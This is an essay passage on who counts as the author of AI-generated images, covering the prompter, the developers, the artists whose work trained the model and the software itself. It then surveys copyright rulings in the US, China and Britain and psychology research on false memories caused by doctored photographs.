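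Signing works in the snail's case because a declaration of love depends on who stands behind it. It works less well for assigning credit. Someone who signs a birthday card sends the greeting but didn't write the verse. Similarly, a user who signs the image of the flooded street becomes answerable for publishing it but doesn't earn praise for the bicycle. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, reports a more general argument from Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who rely on AI can deserve blame for bad results without deserving as much praise for good ones.

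Users may also overestimate their own contribution. Donal Khosrowi, Finola Finn and Elinor Clark, who have developed a framework for dividing credit, explain that a user sees the image that was generated but not the ones other seeds would have produced. A user who saw fifty more images of flooded streets, most of them without a bicycle, would probably claim less credit.

### The developers

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything. The survey *Creativity in AI* (Ismayilzada, Paul and colleagues, 2024) opens with a blunter version, that computers merely do what we order them to do. If that is right, credit for a computer's picture belongs to whoever gave the orders, and the developers gave far more of them than the user did. They chose the sources of the training pictures and designed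 the network, and the Lens team also rewarded its generator for good composition.

The main objection to counting developers as authors is that they only make pictures possible. Their work lets a user get a flooded street with a bicycle, but it also allows one with a dog, or a dry street. Nothing they did explains why the user got this picture rather than another. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark compare developers to a friend who lends a painter a studio rent-free. The painter couldn't have worked without the studio, but the friend isn't the reason any particular painting looks the way it does.

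Taken strictly, this argument would also mean that Harold Cohen was not the author of AARON's drawings, since he wrote rules and let the program determine the individual leaves. It is probably better to treat the difference between AARON and Midjourney as one of degree. The maker of a music box decides which tune it plays, while the maker of a piano leaves that to the pianist. Midjourney is closer to the piano, and AARON is closer to the music box because its drawings all fell within a narrow range that Cohen had worked out himself.

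Developers sometimes influence individual pictures. Suppose a company instructs its prompt rewriter to make every scene heartwarming, and a user who asks only for a cat and an otter gets a heartwarming picture. The person who wrote the instruction has a better claim to be the author of the mood than the user has. But that claim covers only one feature of the picture, and the same feature appears in millions of others.

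### The artists whose work trained the model

Suppose an illustrator spends ten years developing a recognisable style, and someone types her name into a generator to get a picture in that style. The generator couldn't have produced the picture without her work in its training data. If she had used warmer colours, the picture would have been warmer too. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark conclude that an artist in this position may be a co-creator, though a distant one, and that she could reasonably refuse the role because she doesn't know the users or share their values.

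An illustrator whose pictures were used to train an image generator may have a stronger claim to have been wronged than to be the author of what it generates. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, describes Goetze's argument that generators depend on the theft of creative labour. In this argument, artists mix their labour with things anyone may use, such as words and ideas, and companies then train models on the results without permission. If Goetze is right, the illustrator is like a miller whose flour was stolen and baked into bread by someone else. She could be entitled to payment, or to have her pictures removed, without being the author of a picture she never imagined.

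For most pictures, the claim to authorship is also divided among a great many people. Many news photographers influenced how the flooded street looks, but the picture would almost certainly look the same if any one of them had never taken a photograph. They made a large difference as a group, but the group never decided to make anything, and most of its members don't know they belong to it.

### The software

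Some people name software as an author, as the computer scientist Stephen Thaler did when he tried to register a picture for copyright. To deserve to be called an author, a generator would presumably need to have intentions about the picture, have some understanding of it, and be able to take responsibility for it.

Ismayilzada and colleagues take two examples about intention from Berys Gaut. Movements of the earth's crust can produce beautiful and original diamonds, but nobody calls the crust creative, because it isn't an agent. Someone who knocks over paint in a studio is an agent, but if the paint happens to land on a canvas and make a fine picture, that person hasn't been creative either, because the picture was an accident. A generator falls somewhere between the spill and the painter, because its output changes with the prompt, while no request affects where spilled paint lands.

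A functional account of intention starts from this kind of responsiveness and defines an intention as whatever represents a goal, guides the steps toward it and corrects mistakes along the way. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and intentions, whatever it is made of, if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by treating it as though it had them.

*Building Platform Technologies for Symbiotic Creativity in Hong Kong* (2023) proposes similar tests, adapting a scale by the computer scientist Simon Colton. At the first level, a system only produces varied outputs. At the second, it can tell better outputs from worse ones by a measure someone has given it. At the third, it invents its own measures and uses them to choose. The report uses the name "machine artist" only for the top two levels. At the fourth, a system also exchanges ideas about its work with people, and at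 the fifth, it also draws on a memory of its past creations and how people received them. A diffusion model alone is at the first level, and adding an automatic beauty score moves it to the second.

Van Woudenberg and his colleagues deny that language models are authors, and most of their reasons apply equally to models that generate pictures. In 2024, they argued that an author normally knows what they are writing about and writes their own words. ChatGPT picks each word by its probability, they said, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning beliefs or intentions. This seems too weak to rule out intentions, since a complete account of a novelist's brain cells might not mention them either, and few people would conclude that the novelist has none.

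They also argued that ChatGPT had no senses, so nothing connected its remarks about red apples to red apples. Systems that accept photographs as prompts have weakened that argument. But understanding why an abandoned red bicycle is sad takes much more than a connection to red things. A system can write a good paragraph about why the bicycle is sad, and people disagree about whether that is understanding or only familiarity with what others have written.

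Their most durable argument is about what authors are for. Knowing who wrote something lets readers judge that person across many works, ask for explanations, give praise or punishment, decide how seriously to take the text, and work out who owes or is owed compensation. ChatGPT can't fill an author's role in these practices. It can print an apology, but it can't open itself to reproach. An image generator can't fill that role either. The user can ask it to explain the bicycle and may get an interesting answer, but it has no reputation of its own to lose and no money to pay damages.

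One could object that this confuses being an author with what normally follows from being one. A poet who loses all memory of writing a poem can't explain or defend it, but still wrote it. Van Woudenberg and his colleagues could answer that the poet was at least the kind of being who could have answered for it at the time. That answer seems right for most of the things people want from authors, though it makes authorship depend on a social standing that could change. (Moruzzi mentions the computer scientist Advait Sarkar, who argues that people have not always required an author to be a person, so the concept should evolve. It may well, but past changes don't show which way it should go next.)

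They reject Dennett's account partly because it would have us blame ChatGPT for writing something racist, which would be pointless because ChatGPT can't feel guilt or reform itself in response to criticism. A defender of Dennett could accept this but argue that something can have intentions without being accountable for them. A cat stalking a bird intends to catch it, but nobody holds the cat accountable. Generators might have intentions in the same sense without being authors.

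### Planning the bicycle

Planning systems make that possibility more realistic. Suppose a current product receives the prompt for the flooded street, and its language model first writes a plan: overcast light, two rescue workers in the middle distance, and a child's bicycle against a lamp post to suggest that someone is missing. The generator makes a trial image in which the bicycle is floating. The system compares the image with the plan and redraws the bicycle upright.

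On a functional account, the system now has something like an intention about the bicycle, because it represented the goal before the picture existed and corrected the picture when it missed the goal. To test whether the stated purpose affected the picture, one could delete the words about a missing person from the plan, run the system many times and count how often a bicycle still appeared. If the bicycles mostly disappeared, the purpose would have helped to produce them, whereas no change would suggest that the words had little effect.

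Klenk points out that the ability to plan and use tools doesn't mean a system has a human agent's mental states or understanding. The bicycle test would show only that the bicycle was not an accident. That would remove the comparison with spilled paint, but it wouldn't affect the arguments about understanding and accountability.

Planning by the software probably weakens the user's claim to authorship more than it strengthens the software's. When the bicycle came from the random seed, a user who noticed it and kept it was at least the first to see a point in it. But if a planner added it to suggest a missing child, the user is more like the Florentine prior, who ordered a picture and let someone else decide how to make it moving.

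### A portrait signed with a formula

In October 2018 Christie's in New York sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat, printed on canvas. The auction house had expected $7,000 to $10,000, but it sold for about $432,000. In the corner, where a painter would sign, is this formula:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

It describes two networks trained against each other, like the pair that completed the Iberian pots. $D$ classifies pictures as real ($x$) or generated, and $G$ makes the generated ones from random numbers $z$. Here, the real pictures were 15,000 portraits from six centuries.

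The formula is an odd signature because it doesn't identify who made the portrait, just as the lens equation doesn't identify who took a photograph. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had published the formula in 2014, and many other people had used it to train networks on faces, bedrooms and handwritten digits.

Obvious, a collective of three Frenchmen, trained the networks, picked the portrait from the output, had it printed and framed, and invented a Belamy family for the sitter. They relied on code that Robbie Barrat, a young American artist and programmer, had shared online. Obvious signed the portrait as the algorithm's work, but received the publicity and a share of the money themselves.

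Crediting the algorithm plausibly helped the sale, because a portrait by a machine was news in a way that a blurred print by three little-known artists would not have been. It also drew attention away from Barrat and from the painters of the 15,000 portraits. The introduction to the Hong Kong report still credits the machine. It uses the portrait to illustrate a machine creator that has gone from tool to companion, and doesn't mention Obvious or Barrat.

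None of this proves that the algorithm wasn't the author, since a true attribution can also be profitable. But it is a reason to ask who gains when someone credits a machine. A firm that sells a generator has an interest in the opposite claim too, that its customers are the artists.

### All of them together

Calling everyone involved an author doesn't settle disputes like the one over the portrait, because we still need some way to decide who is in the group. Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, argue that creative work has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, and that the idea of the solitary author conceals this. They are right to correct the romantic picture of the writer working alone, but a novelist also depends on paper mills and public libraries, and nobody lists those as co-authors.

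Sofie Vlaad's answer, which she first published in 2024 and keeps in the 2026 thesis, is that developers and prompter are authors together. She borrows an idea from the philosopher Christy Mag Uidhir, who treats authorship as a relation between a person, a work and a description of the work. Charlie Kaufman is the author of *Being John Malkovich* as a script, and Spike Jonze is its author as a film. In conjunctive authorship, two parties $A$ and $B$ are together the author of a work $w$ under the description $F$, though neither is by itself:

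$$\text{Author}(\{A,B\}, w, F), \quad \text{but not}\ \text{Author}(A, w, F)\ \text{or}\ \text{Author}(B, w, F)$$

Boris Eldagsen won a photography prize with *The Electrician*, a picture generated with DALL-E 2. Vlaad concludes that he and the system's developers are its author only as a pair, because the picture wouldn't exist if the developers hadn't designed DALL-E 2 or if Eldagsen hadn't asked it for two women in the style of the 1940s. She contrasts this with music composed by dice, where one person both designs the system and sets it going.

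A photograph needs both a camera and someone to point it, and ordinary photographers don't design their cameras, but we don't say that a photographer and the camera's designers are authors only as a pair. A necessary contribution is therefore not enough for authorship. Vlaad could correctly reply that a generator contributes much more of what we see than a camera does, but the argument would then depend on the size and kind of the contribution. Kaufman and Jonze also knew that they were making the same film, while DALL-E 2's developers had presumably never heard of *The Electrician* until it made the news.

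Vlaad also proposes that the generator is itself an artwork and its developers are the artists. Dominic Lopes defines computer art as art that is interactive because it runs on a computer. DALL-E 2 runs on a computer and responds to prompts, so the hard part, as Vlaad admits, is showing that it is art. Vlaad argues that classing it as art helps explain who made what. Users would then be an audience whose interactions sometimes produce further artworks. This proposal gives the developers credit for what they built, but it leaves open who made any given output. Since a spreadsheet is also interactive, the proposal depends heavily on the claim that DALL-E 2 is art.

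Vlaad's thesis argues instead that AI-generated texts have no author, and that the person who prompts them is a curator who discovers the text rather than creating it. Someone can now use the same words to ask one product for both a poem about a flooded street and an illustration to go with it. It would be strange if the illustration had joint authors and the poem had none. The thesis calls its chapter on pictures a preliminary investigation, and the idea of the curator would extend naturally to pictures.

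Khosrowi, Finn and Clark avoid deciding who is in and who is out. They think it is usually misleading to ask for *the* creator, and propose to share credit according to what each contributor did. Their framework asks seven main questions:

- *Relevance and redundancy.* What would the picture have looked like without this contribution, and could someone else easily have supplied it?
- *Control.* How precisely and reliably could the contributor steer the result? This counts even if they never had to intervene.
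- *Originality.* Was the contribution new, and particular to them?
- *Time and effort.* What share of the work did they do? For software this means computation.
- *Leadership.* Did they guide the work with a specific aim in mind?
- *Independence.* Did they act on their own initiative or follow detailed guidance?
- *Directness.* Did they help to make this picture, or only make pictures possible?

These criteria are all matters of degree, and none is necessary or sufficient. A low score for directness reduces the importance of the others, which usually rules out developers as authors despite their enormous effort. Software can't score on leadership, because it has no intentions, but it can score on control. On this view, a user who types "cat on a mat" and picks one of four results has a weaker claim to authorship than the generator. An illustrator has a much stronger claim if she starts from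 her own sketch, poses a hand exactly as she wants it and revises until the picture matches her idea.

The framework explains these two cases well, but it has no weights, and the middle cases depend on them. Take only leadership and control, and give the user who kept the flooded street 0.7 for leadership and 0.2 for control. (The numbers are invented.) The generator gets 0 and 0.8. If both count equally, the averages are

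$$\text{user} = \frac{0.7 + 0.2}{2} = 0.45, \qquad \text{generator} = \frac{0 + 0.8}{2} = 0.40.$$

If control counts twice as much as leadership, they become

$$\text{user} = \frac{0.7 + 2(0.2)}{3} \approx 0.37, \qquad \text{generator} = \frac{0 + 2(0.8)}{3} \approx 0.53.$$

The user gets more credit under one set of weights and the generator under the other, and nothing about the flooded street shows which weights are right. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark don't promise definitive verdicts, so this limits their account without refuting it. Counting computation as effort is harder to defend, since it seems to give a wasteful generator more credit than an efficient one for the same picture.

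Klenk notices a tension in this debate. People deny that a generator is an author because it only seems to meet the conditions, and then give it another role that we normally reserve for people, such as co-author. Khosrowi, Finn and Clark argue for including the generator in the credit. If a friend had sketched the cats in response to the same vague request, she would get credit, so leaving out a generator that did much the same thing looks arbitrary. It would also leave some of the credit unassigned.

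### No one

It may be fine if nobody gets credit for a generated image, since a sunset is no worse for having nobody to credit.

A generated picture is an artefact, because people built the machine that made it and somebody usually asked for it. Philosophers often describe artefacts as the intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artefact must have an author. In *Artifacts Without Authors*, Irmak (2024) argues that generative AI has produced new examples of artefacts without one. Klenk groups Irmak with Tamer Nawar, who also holds that such works can be authorless and writes of "authorship gaps".

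Much of the view's plausibility comes from the weaknesses of the other candidates. The user didn't intend the bicycle, the developers didn't make this picture, the photographers never imagined it, and the software can't be held responsible for it. Treating them as a group doesn't help, because people who each lack the relevant intention also lack it as a group unless they have made some plan together.

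A generated picture may also have no author in the way that a path worn across a field has none. People walking to the bus stop made the path without meaning to, and it has no author even though it is useful and human activity explains its shape. The picture of the flooded street differs because somebody asked for it. The authorless view therefore works best for a picture that an unattended program requested and nobody has looked at. It works less well for a picture made from a long and detailed prompt, and hardly at all for the one whose user spent a month getting the bicycle right. Someone could hold that many generated pictures, but not all, have no author.

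If a picture has no author, viewers can't use the author's intentions to determine what it means. Vlaad's paper *Texts Without Authors* compares six theories of literary meaning and finds that only two show any promise for AI-generated writing. Conventionalism holds that the conventions of a language fix what a text means. The other theory, a form of hypothetical intentionalism, treats the author as a figure that readers construct together. Theories that rely on a real author's intentions, or on the best guess about them, don't work because there is no such author. Vlaad's thesis settles on the constructed author.

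That choice is awkward for pictures of invented events. If the flooded street belongs to a series about an earthquake that never happened, viewers who construct a press photographer as its author are imagining a witness to that earthquake. They could instead construct an artist wondering what such a disaster would look like, and the bicycle would then be a symbol the artist chose rather than something a photographer happened to find. Viewers need a caption or the place where the picture appears to know which author to construct.

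Nobody deserves praise for thinking of the bicycle, but the user can still deserve some for finding the picture, as a collector does for spotting a good snapshot at a flea market. An authorless work can also gain an author later. Van Woudenberg and his colleagues allow for this when someone makes a text their own, and a user who reworks the picture around the bicycle does more to make it their own than one who only signs it.

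### Dividing up the Cascadia earthquake

Authorship of the slideshow "The 2001 Great Cascadia 9.1 Earthquake & Tsunami" is easier to assign in parts than as a whole. Mag Uidhir's third term helps here, because someone can author a work as a story without authoring it as a set of pictures.

The idea of a great Cascadia earthquake belongs to the researchers who established that one struck in 1700 and that the fault could break again. The slideshow's maker moved it to 2001, which produced an event nobody had described and let the maker give the pictures the look of news from that period. That contribution is real but small, comparable to a novelist's first note. If a chatbot suggested the date, the maker gets credit only for accepting it.

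The maker has a much stronger claim to authorship of the title and captions, if they wrote them, because these words tie the pictures to one earthquake in one year. But a language model could now write the captions just as easily, and then Vlaad's account of authorless texts would apply to the words too.

Nobody has a good claim to most of what appears in the individual images. If the maker asked for a press conference with a collapsed building behind it, they can claim the press conference and the building. They can claim details such as the cut of an official's jacket or the number of microphones only if they noticed them and kept working on the picture to get them right. News photographers as a group supplied much of the look, and Midjourney's developers supplied some of the polish. An image that the maker revised twenty times may be mostly theirs, while another in the same slideshow that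 they kept from the first attempt has effectively no author.

A maker is the author of the selection if they went through the outputs and had reasons for what they kept. An anthologist can be the author of an anthology of anonymous ballads without having written any of them, and choosing one image of a tsunami after rejecting forty bad ones takes the same sort of judgement. A maker who posted every image the software returned couldn't claim authorship on this basis.

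The maker's claim to authorship is strongest for the order of the pictures. No single picture contains the story of a region that suffers a disaster, hears from its officials and starts to clear up. That story comes from putting the clean-up last, and in March 2023 a person almost certainly chose that order. A user who now types "make a slideshow of a great Cascadia earthquake in 2001" may get the captions, pictures, selection and order back together, and would then have contributed little more than the date.

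## How copyright law has answered the question

Copyright gives the author of a work an exclusive right to copy and sell it for a limited time. A court that hears a dispute over a machine-made picture therefore has to decide whether anyone is its author. American courts have decided such cases since the nineteenth century. Courts and legislatures elsewhere have reached different answers, partly because they mean different things by "author".

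### Oscar Wilde in the studio

In 1882 the photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde in New York. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies without permission and argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court disagreed. It defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". It held that Sarony had given visible form to his own idea by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, arranging the light and evoking the expression he wanted.

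Under this concept, the author is the person whose choices explain why the picture looks as it does. The Court distinguished Sarony's portrait from a "mere mechanical reproduction", so it did not hold that every photograph has an author.

Later courts applied the test to each feature of a photograph separately. In a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his back, an appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church behind them. If a press photographer came across a real red bicycle in a flooded street, the copyright would cover the framing and perhaps the treatment of the light, but a rival could photograph the same bicycle an hour later.

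### A machine without a widow

When the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, he listed his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author and claimed no human contribution. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and applicants have to state the author's nationality. These provisions make little sense for software. Earlier courts had refused copyright for a wildflower garden and rejected a lawsuit brought in the name of a monkey that took photographs. Another court held that copyright could not protect messages supposedly written by spiritual beings, but could protect the way people had compiled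 them into a book.

An author in this sense is a human being, someone who can own property and leave heirs, so the court did not need to ask whether the software had intentions. Even a future generator that fully understood why an abandoned bicycle is sad would not qualify. Someone who thinks software can be an author in the ordinary sense can therefore accept *Thaler* as a correct reading of an American statute.

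IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explains that the court left open how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place but does not mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

### The cat's human hand

Most people who use generators claim to have contributed something. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which draws on more than 10,000 public comments, concludes that prompts alone do not give users of current technology enough control to be authors.

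The argument depends on the distinction between ideas, which anyone may use, and expression, the form someone gives them. A flooded street with an abandoned bicycle is an idea, and a picture of it with a particular angle, light and arrangement is an expression of that idea. The Office follows a 1989 Supreme Court decision in treating the author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed expression, and it thinks the generator does most of that translating.

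To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified fog, soft light and highly detailed wood. The picture included the glasses and pipe but not the detailed wood. The software supplied the breed, pose and facial expression, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different picture.

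The second cat is weaker evidence than it looks. If the user had fixed the seed, the software would have produced nearly the same cat twice, but the user would have had no more say over the breed. The Office recognises this elsewhere in the report, where it says the issue is how much control a person had, not whether they could foresee the result. It says this to distinguish generated images from the drip paintings of Jackson Pollock, who chose the colours and the number of layers and made the movements himself.

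The Office gives two reasons why revising a prompt many times does not help. First, American copyright rewards original expression, not hard work, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 1991 case about a telephone directory. Second, each new prompt only "re-rolls" the dice, giving the user more pictures to choose from. The second reason fits software that starts from new random noise each time better than it fits a user's request to stand the bicycle upright and leave everything else where it was.

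Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a prompt should be enough if it is so detailed that the output reflects the user's original conception. The Office accepts that a detailed prompt can contain expression, but says the prompt does not currently control what the system does with that expression. It would reconsider if users gained more control. It also expects that programs that rewrite prompts could further weaken the user's claim.

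People can still hold copyright in parts of a work that contains generated material. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image generator a drawing of a mask with roses growing from it. The US Copyright Office registered what remained visible of the drawing, such as the outline of the mask and the placing of the leaves, but not the realistic lips or the shadows the software added. It also registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures in Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual Midjourney images.

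The Cascadia slideshow would probably get similar treatment. If its maker wrote the captions and chose the order of the pictures, they could own both. Anyone could copy a single picture of the press conference, unless the maker had reworked it enough to own the changes.

### 624 prompts

Jason Allen is testing the U.S. Copyright Office's position in court. In 2022 his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how he made it. He entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, getting a grid of four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations and picked the version he wanted. Then he enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program.

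The Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused his application in December 2022. According to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer, it turned down two requests to reconsider before Allen sued in September 2024.

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that in August 2025 Allen compared his use of AI to using a camera. He argues that photographers own pictures in which chance played a part, so he should not lose his copyright because of an element he did not plan. He also points out that physically making a picture has never been a requirement. His lawyers cite an article by the legal scholar Christine Haight Farley for the claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The government answers that the Supreme Court did not consider any assistants. This is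 a fair answer about precedent, but if the claim is true, the founding case on photographers' choices may have upheld the copyright of a man who gave instructions to assistants.

The government compares Allen to an art collector who describes a painting, rejects several attempts and accepts one. In its view, Allen supplied ideas about subject, tone, colour and style, and Midjourney expressed them. It cites the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes. It also quotes a warning in Midjourney's guide that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

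Allen would not show the Office his prompts, because revealing them might be like explaining a magic trick. This probably hurt his case, since a close match between a detailed prompt and the picture would have been his best evidence that he controlled the result.

The government adds that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. Even if they didn't, the earlier results presumably affected what Allen typed next. The missing prompts might have shown whether he was working toward an image he had in mind or generating images until he got one he liked.

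Allen also relies on a 1951 decision about engravings copied from old paintings. The judge suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand jump, the copyist could adopt the accidental variation and own it. The government replies that the remark was not part of the ruling and concerned marks the copyist had made. As the government reads it, a person can adopt their own accidents but can't become the author of expression that something else produced by approving it. Allen concedes that picking one shell from a beach may not make someone its owner.

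Both sides asked the Colorado court to decide the case without a trial and had finished their written arguments by May 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May.

The ruling may be narrow. The court is reviewing whether the U.S. Copyright Office acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had, so if Allen wins, the court will probably tell the Office to reconsider his application rather than order it to register the picture. The Office also says that the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English.

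Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset over a building and had software redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office repeatedly refused to register the result, and he filed a second lawsuit on 8 May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates suggests that his case may be stronger than Allen's because he started from his own photograph, which makes it unclear what he should disclaim.

### Is there a double standard?

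The legal scholar Danny Friedmann argues that copyright law applies a double standard by requiring a kind of control from people who use generators that it doesn't require from other artists. Allen makes much the same complaint. A tourist who holds a phone above a crowd and presses the button without looking will normally own the copyright in the photograph, while Allen can't register the image he got after entering 624 prompts.

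The best reply is that the same test gives different results because photographers and prompters contribute different things. A photographer does not own what chance or the world put in front of the lens, as the case of the father and daughter shows, but does contribute the angle, the framing and the moment, which are expression. Midjourney usually supplies the angle and the framing, so the prompter contributes only a subject and a style, which are ideas.

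I think that reply is missing something about the tourist, who did not really choose an angle either.

 

A strict court could say that such a photograph has no author, but courts seldom look that closely at snapshots, and nobody routinely asks photographers to disclaim the parts of a picture they did not create, such as a sunset. So Friedmann has a point about how much proof the law demands in practice. Courts could fix this consistently by examining blind snapshots more strictly, but that would not help Allen.

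### A portrait in Beijing

On 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a similar question in favour of the user. The claimant, Li, had used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. A blogger, Liu, used the image without Li's watermark to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about 70 dollars).

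The court treated the generator as a tool. Li had chosen the prompts and their order, set the technical parameters, and adjusted them after seeing the first results. The court found that these choices showed intellectual effort and personal aesthetic judgement. It rejected the software as an author because only people and organisations can be authors under Chinese law. It also rejected the software's developers, who had made the tool but had not planned this picture.

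The American and Chinese positions are closer than the results suggest, since both require a human author and allow the use of machines. The Beijing court noted that other people, using their own prompts and settings, would get different pictures, which it took as a sign that Li's choices had shaped the portrait. The US Copyright Office infers that a user's choices did not settle the result, because the same prompt gives different pictures. Both observations are correct, and Li's choices influenced the picture without determining it. The two authorities disagree about whether that influence is enough to make Li the author.

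The user who typed one prompt and kept the image of the flooded street would find it harder than Li did to be recognized as the author in a Beijing court, because that user adjusted nothing.

### Whoever made the arrangements

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines "computer-generated" works as those generated by computer with no human author. Under section 9(3), the author of such a picture "shall be taken to be" the person who undertook the "arrangements necessary" for its creation.

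This concept of the author as an organiser resembles the Act's definition of a film producer. The organiser need not have imagined or chosen anything in the picture. If an unattended program produced an image of a ruined town that nobody ever looked at, the person who set the program running could still be the image's legal author.

The law is less clear about who made the arrangements when a user types a prompt into a company's product. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court considered the images that appear on screen during a video game of pool. It held that the player was not their author and had not made the necessary arrangements, because the player had only played the game. The author was the person who had designed the game's appearance and written its program. A developer could cite the case to claim authorship of a generated image, although a prompter, unlike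 a pool player, asks for a particular picture.

The section is also hard to reconcile with the rest of copyright law. Copyright protects an artistic work only if it is original, and British courts now take this to mean that the work is its author's own intellectual creation. A work that by definition has no human author can hardly pass that test. In March 2026 the British government said it would prefer to repeal the protection for computer-generated works, but this does not by itself change the law. Repeal would not affect users who contribute enough to be authors in the ordinary way.

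### Owning a picture without being its author

The words "shall be taken to be" imply that the person section 9(3) names did not author the work in the usual sense. The Act gives that person no right to be identified as the author, and protection lasts for 50 years from when the work was made and does not depend on how long anyone lives.

American law uses a similar fiction for employees. If a staff photographer takes a picture as part of the job, the Copyright Act treats the employer as its author. Copyrights can also be sold or inherited, so a copyright's owner may not be the person who made the work. A poet's grandchildren, for example, may own the copyright in poems they didn't write.

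Legislators can have good reasons to separate ownership from authorship, because copyright is meant to encourage people to make and publish things. The British provision was designed to reward investment in computer-generated work. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, defended the opposite policy on similar grounds. She stated in the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine "would undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright". Evidence about what encourages artists could support either policy, but it would not show who thought of what an image depicts.

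If someone in London and someone in Seattle each enter the same twenty-word prompt and keep the first picture they get, they have contributed equally to their pictures. Yet the Londoner may own a copyright under section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, while the US Copyright Office would refuse to register the Seattle picture.

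## Who is responsible when an invented past is taken for real

A person can mislead people with a picture without owning it or being its author. If someone in London and someone in Seattle each post a generated image of a flood as a photograph of a real disaster, the law may treat their copyright claims differently, but their readers form the same false belief. How much this matters depends partly on how false pictures affect the people who see them, which psychologists were testing long before image generators existed.

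### Two protests and a handshake

In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed participants either original or doctored photographs of two protests, one in Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989 and one against war in Rome in 2003. UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007) reports 299 participants. A teaching summary, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, lists 187 Italian undergraduates, nearly all studying psychology, so the others were presumably the older adults who also took part. People who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the number of protesters. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture remembered more violence, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join a future protest.

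Both protests happened, so the experiment doesn't show that a picture can plant a whole event in someone's mind. It may not show false memory in the strict sense either. Presumably few participants were in Beijing in 1989, and someone who raises their estimate of a crowd's size after seeing a photograph of a bigger crowd is reasoning sensibly from bad evidence.

Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013) did test whole invented events in *False memories of fabricated political events*. In May 2010 the online magazine Slate invited its readers to look back at some "notable political moments", and 5,269 took part. Each saw captioned pictures of three real events and one invented event out of five. In one invented event, Barack Obama shook hands with the Iranian president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. In another, George W. Bush hosted a baseball player at his ranch while New Orleans was flooded.

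Half the readers said they remembered the invented event, and 27% of all readers said they remembered seeing it. The share who remembered the event ranged from 31% for Bush hosting a guest at his ranch to 68% for an attack advertisement that Hillary Clinton never aired. Responses differed by political leaning for two of the five invented events. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to remember the Bush event, and conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember seeing Obama's handshake. When readers were then told that one of the four events they had read about was false, 63% identified it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. About a quarter of all readers had claimed to remember the invented event and then failed to identify it as false.

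Frenda and colleagues explain this with a theory called source monitoring. Memories aren't stored with a record of where they came from, so people work out the source afterwards, quickly and often without noticing, from how vivid and familiar the memory seems. A picture can make an imagined event so vivid that people mistake it for one they lived through.

The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the pictures, because no group read the captions alone. One of the five cases paired a genuine photograph with a false caption, and 65% of readers still remembered the invented quarrel it described. Readers who remembered more of the true events were also more likely to remember the false one. Frenda and colleagues take this as a sign that politically informed people may be more vulnerable, but some readers may just have been quick to tick "I remember".

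### Five seconds a picture

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, repeated the idea with AI. They showed 200 Americans 24 photographs in two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for another two, and then showed them a second set of images. Each group saw either the same photographs, AI-generated videos of them, a set in which AI had altered half the photographs, or AI-generated videos of that altered set. The alterations included adding a military vehicle, changing a woman's expression and removing signs of melting ice. The participants then answered questions about the original photographs.

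| What the group saw the second time | Wrong answers out of 12 | Confidence in them (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Videos of the same photographs | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Altered photographs | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Videos of altered photographs | 4.6 | 5.4 |

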